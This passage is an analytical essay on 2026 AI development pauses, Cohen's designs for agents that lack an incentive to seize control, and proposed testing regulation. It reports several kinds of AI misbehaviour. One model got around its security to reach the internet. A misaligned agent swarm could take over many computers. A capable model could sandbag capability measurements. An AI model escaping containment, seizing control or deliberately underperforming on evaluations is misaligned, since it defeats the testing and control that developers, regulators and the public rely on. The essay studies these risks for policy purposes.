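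Amodei believes that Anthropic reduces the danger from AI built by others. He argues that companies copy safety practices that help a competitor recruit staff, and that carefully built AI can defend against the careless kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe they could not.

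In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi (thezvi) replies that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic would find out if it couldn't build AI safely. This is the best objection to the promise, because a company would find out mainly by testing, and if its tests can't reveal the problem, it will never have the evidence that would make it stop. Zvi also thinks America's lead over China is large enough to make the first reason fairly weak. He wants Amodei to say whether a pause that included everyone would be desirable.

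Cohen (2026), in *The loss of control of AI*, offers designs that lack the incentive to seize control. An agent could judge each action by the worst outcome it finds plausible, imitate people, or care only about the near future. His example of the third design is an agent in a sealed room whose task ends before anyone opens the door. It might understand how its actions affect the outside world, but it would have no reason to care. Cohen thinks all these designs unavoidably make a system less capable. A company that adopted one while its competitors did not would fall behind, so he concludes that countries will have to coordinate.

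Declining to build these systems also means losing real benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Cohen accepts that some long-term planning agents would be "magnificent". But his ban wouldn't stop all AI research, and drug discovery might do well enough with the systems it exempts. The number of people a ban would harm depends on how much better the forbidden agents would be at drug discovery, which nobody knows.

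### What developers held back in 2026

In February, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor, the company wanted to avoid slowing down. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, an imagined scenario on the forum LessWrong, quotes the replacement policy. If Anthropic leads its competitors, it must "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it has used up its lead. In the scenario, pausing with a two-month lead costs the company perhaps $2 billion of its market value a day, and its managers choose the cheapest fixes. The numbers are guesses, but the pressure is plausible.

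The summer's incidents brought the first large pauses. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately stopped running its most capable models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet, and reviewed each kind of work before allowing it to resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

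The new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) calls this a "severe efficiency tax". The overhead is considerable, but it is a much smaller sacrifice than not running the models at all.

Anthropic halted its hacking evaluations in July. At the end of August, it disclosed that it had also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Fortune (2026) observed that the two companies now seemed to be competing to look more concerned about safety, while both were reportedly preparing to go public.

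In late September OpenAI paused training again, after a model got around its security to reach the internet, and halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and that the company said it had to weigh the model's ability against its unauthorised behaviour. Testing worked here, because it revealed a problem and the company held the model back. But the rest of the programme continued, and by 1 December AISI had tested the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra.

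On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models and was moving technical staff to safety work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei said that no incident or credible concern about one had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*).

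Critics doubt how much the delay means. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month, and it released two models on 9 November. The company also decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the 14-day wait. The article still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Anthropic's longer delay of Claude Mythos, from February to June, drew less attention, though Amodei says the company probably lost much of a lead of several months because of it.

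These developers stopped because their containers or monitors weren't good enough, or because a model had misbehaved, and they expected to continue once they had fixed the problem. None of them said that it had stopped because a system couldn't be tested safely. Most of the pauses lasted weeks, which is reasonable if better engineering will make the next test both safe and informative. Cohen and colleagues are worried about a system that can't be tested both safely and informatively, even with better engineering.

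### Calls for a common pace, and rules on testing

Both companies now want rules for everyone, because a company that slows down alone falls behind. Amodei's September essay proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, having companies in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of progress, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over a large share of the computers on the internet.

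In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane (2026), promised that the company would slow or stop work on systems it "cannot sufficiently safeguard". He also said that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, until it can be done safely. This is close to a commitment not to build, though OpenAI would decide for itself what counts as safe. Lotz reports that on 30 November OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further, proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

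Existing and proposed laws mostly call for more assessment and testing. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei asked in June for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. California's SB 53 already requires some risk assessment, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. By September, California's legislature had passed SB 813, which would set up a process for approving independent assessors, and AB 1405, which would regulate AI auditors. The White House accord that Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies signed in September is voluntary.

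Mandatory testing assumes that the tests are safe enough to run. That may eventually be false for tests of loss of control, and a law that required a test with a tiny s and a sizeable t would make people less safe. Lawmakers could reduce the problem by setting standards for containers and by letting a regulator forbid tests as well as require them. Lehane supports a narrower rule that would require a company to promptly notify any organisation whose protected systems or confidential data its models break into during development or evaluation.

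Amodei's November proposals, described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, come closest to letting a regulator refuse. Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Nobody could use a much more capable model to develop the next one until 60 to 90 days had passed, except for safety work. Amodei would set limits by ability instead of computing power and block models that crossed a threshold without matching improvements in safety, but he proposed no specific thresholds.

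Such a regulator could enforce something like Cohen's ban for a particular model, but it would rely on measurements of ability, which a capable model could distort by sandbagging. It would also need inside access to the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised outside evaluators employee-level access, but Zvi says neither has fully provided it, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.
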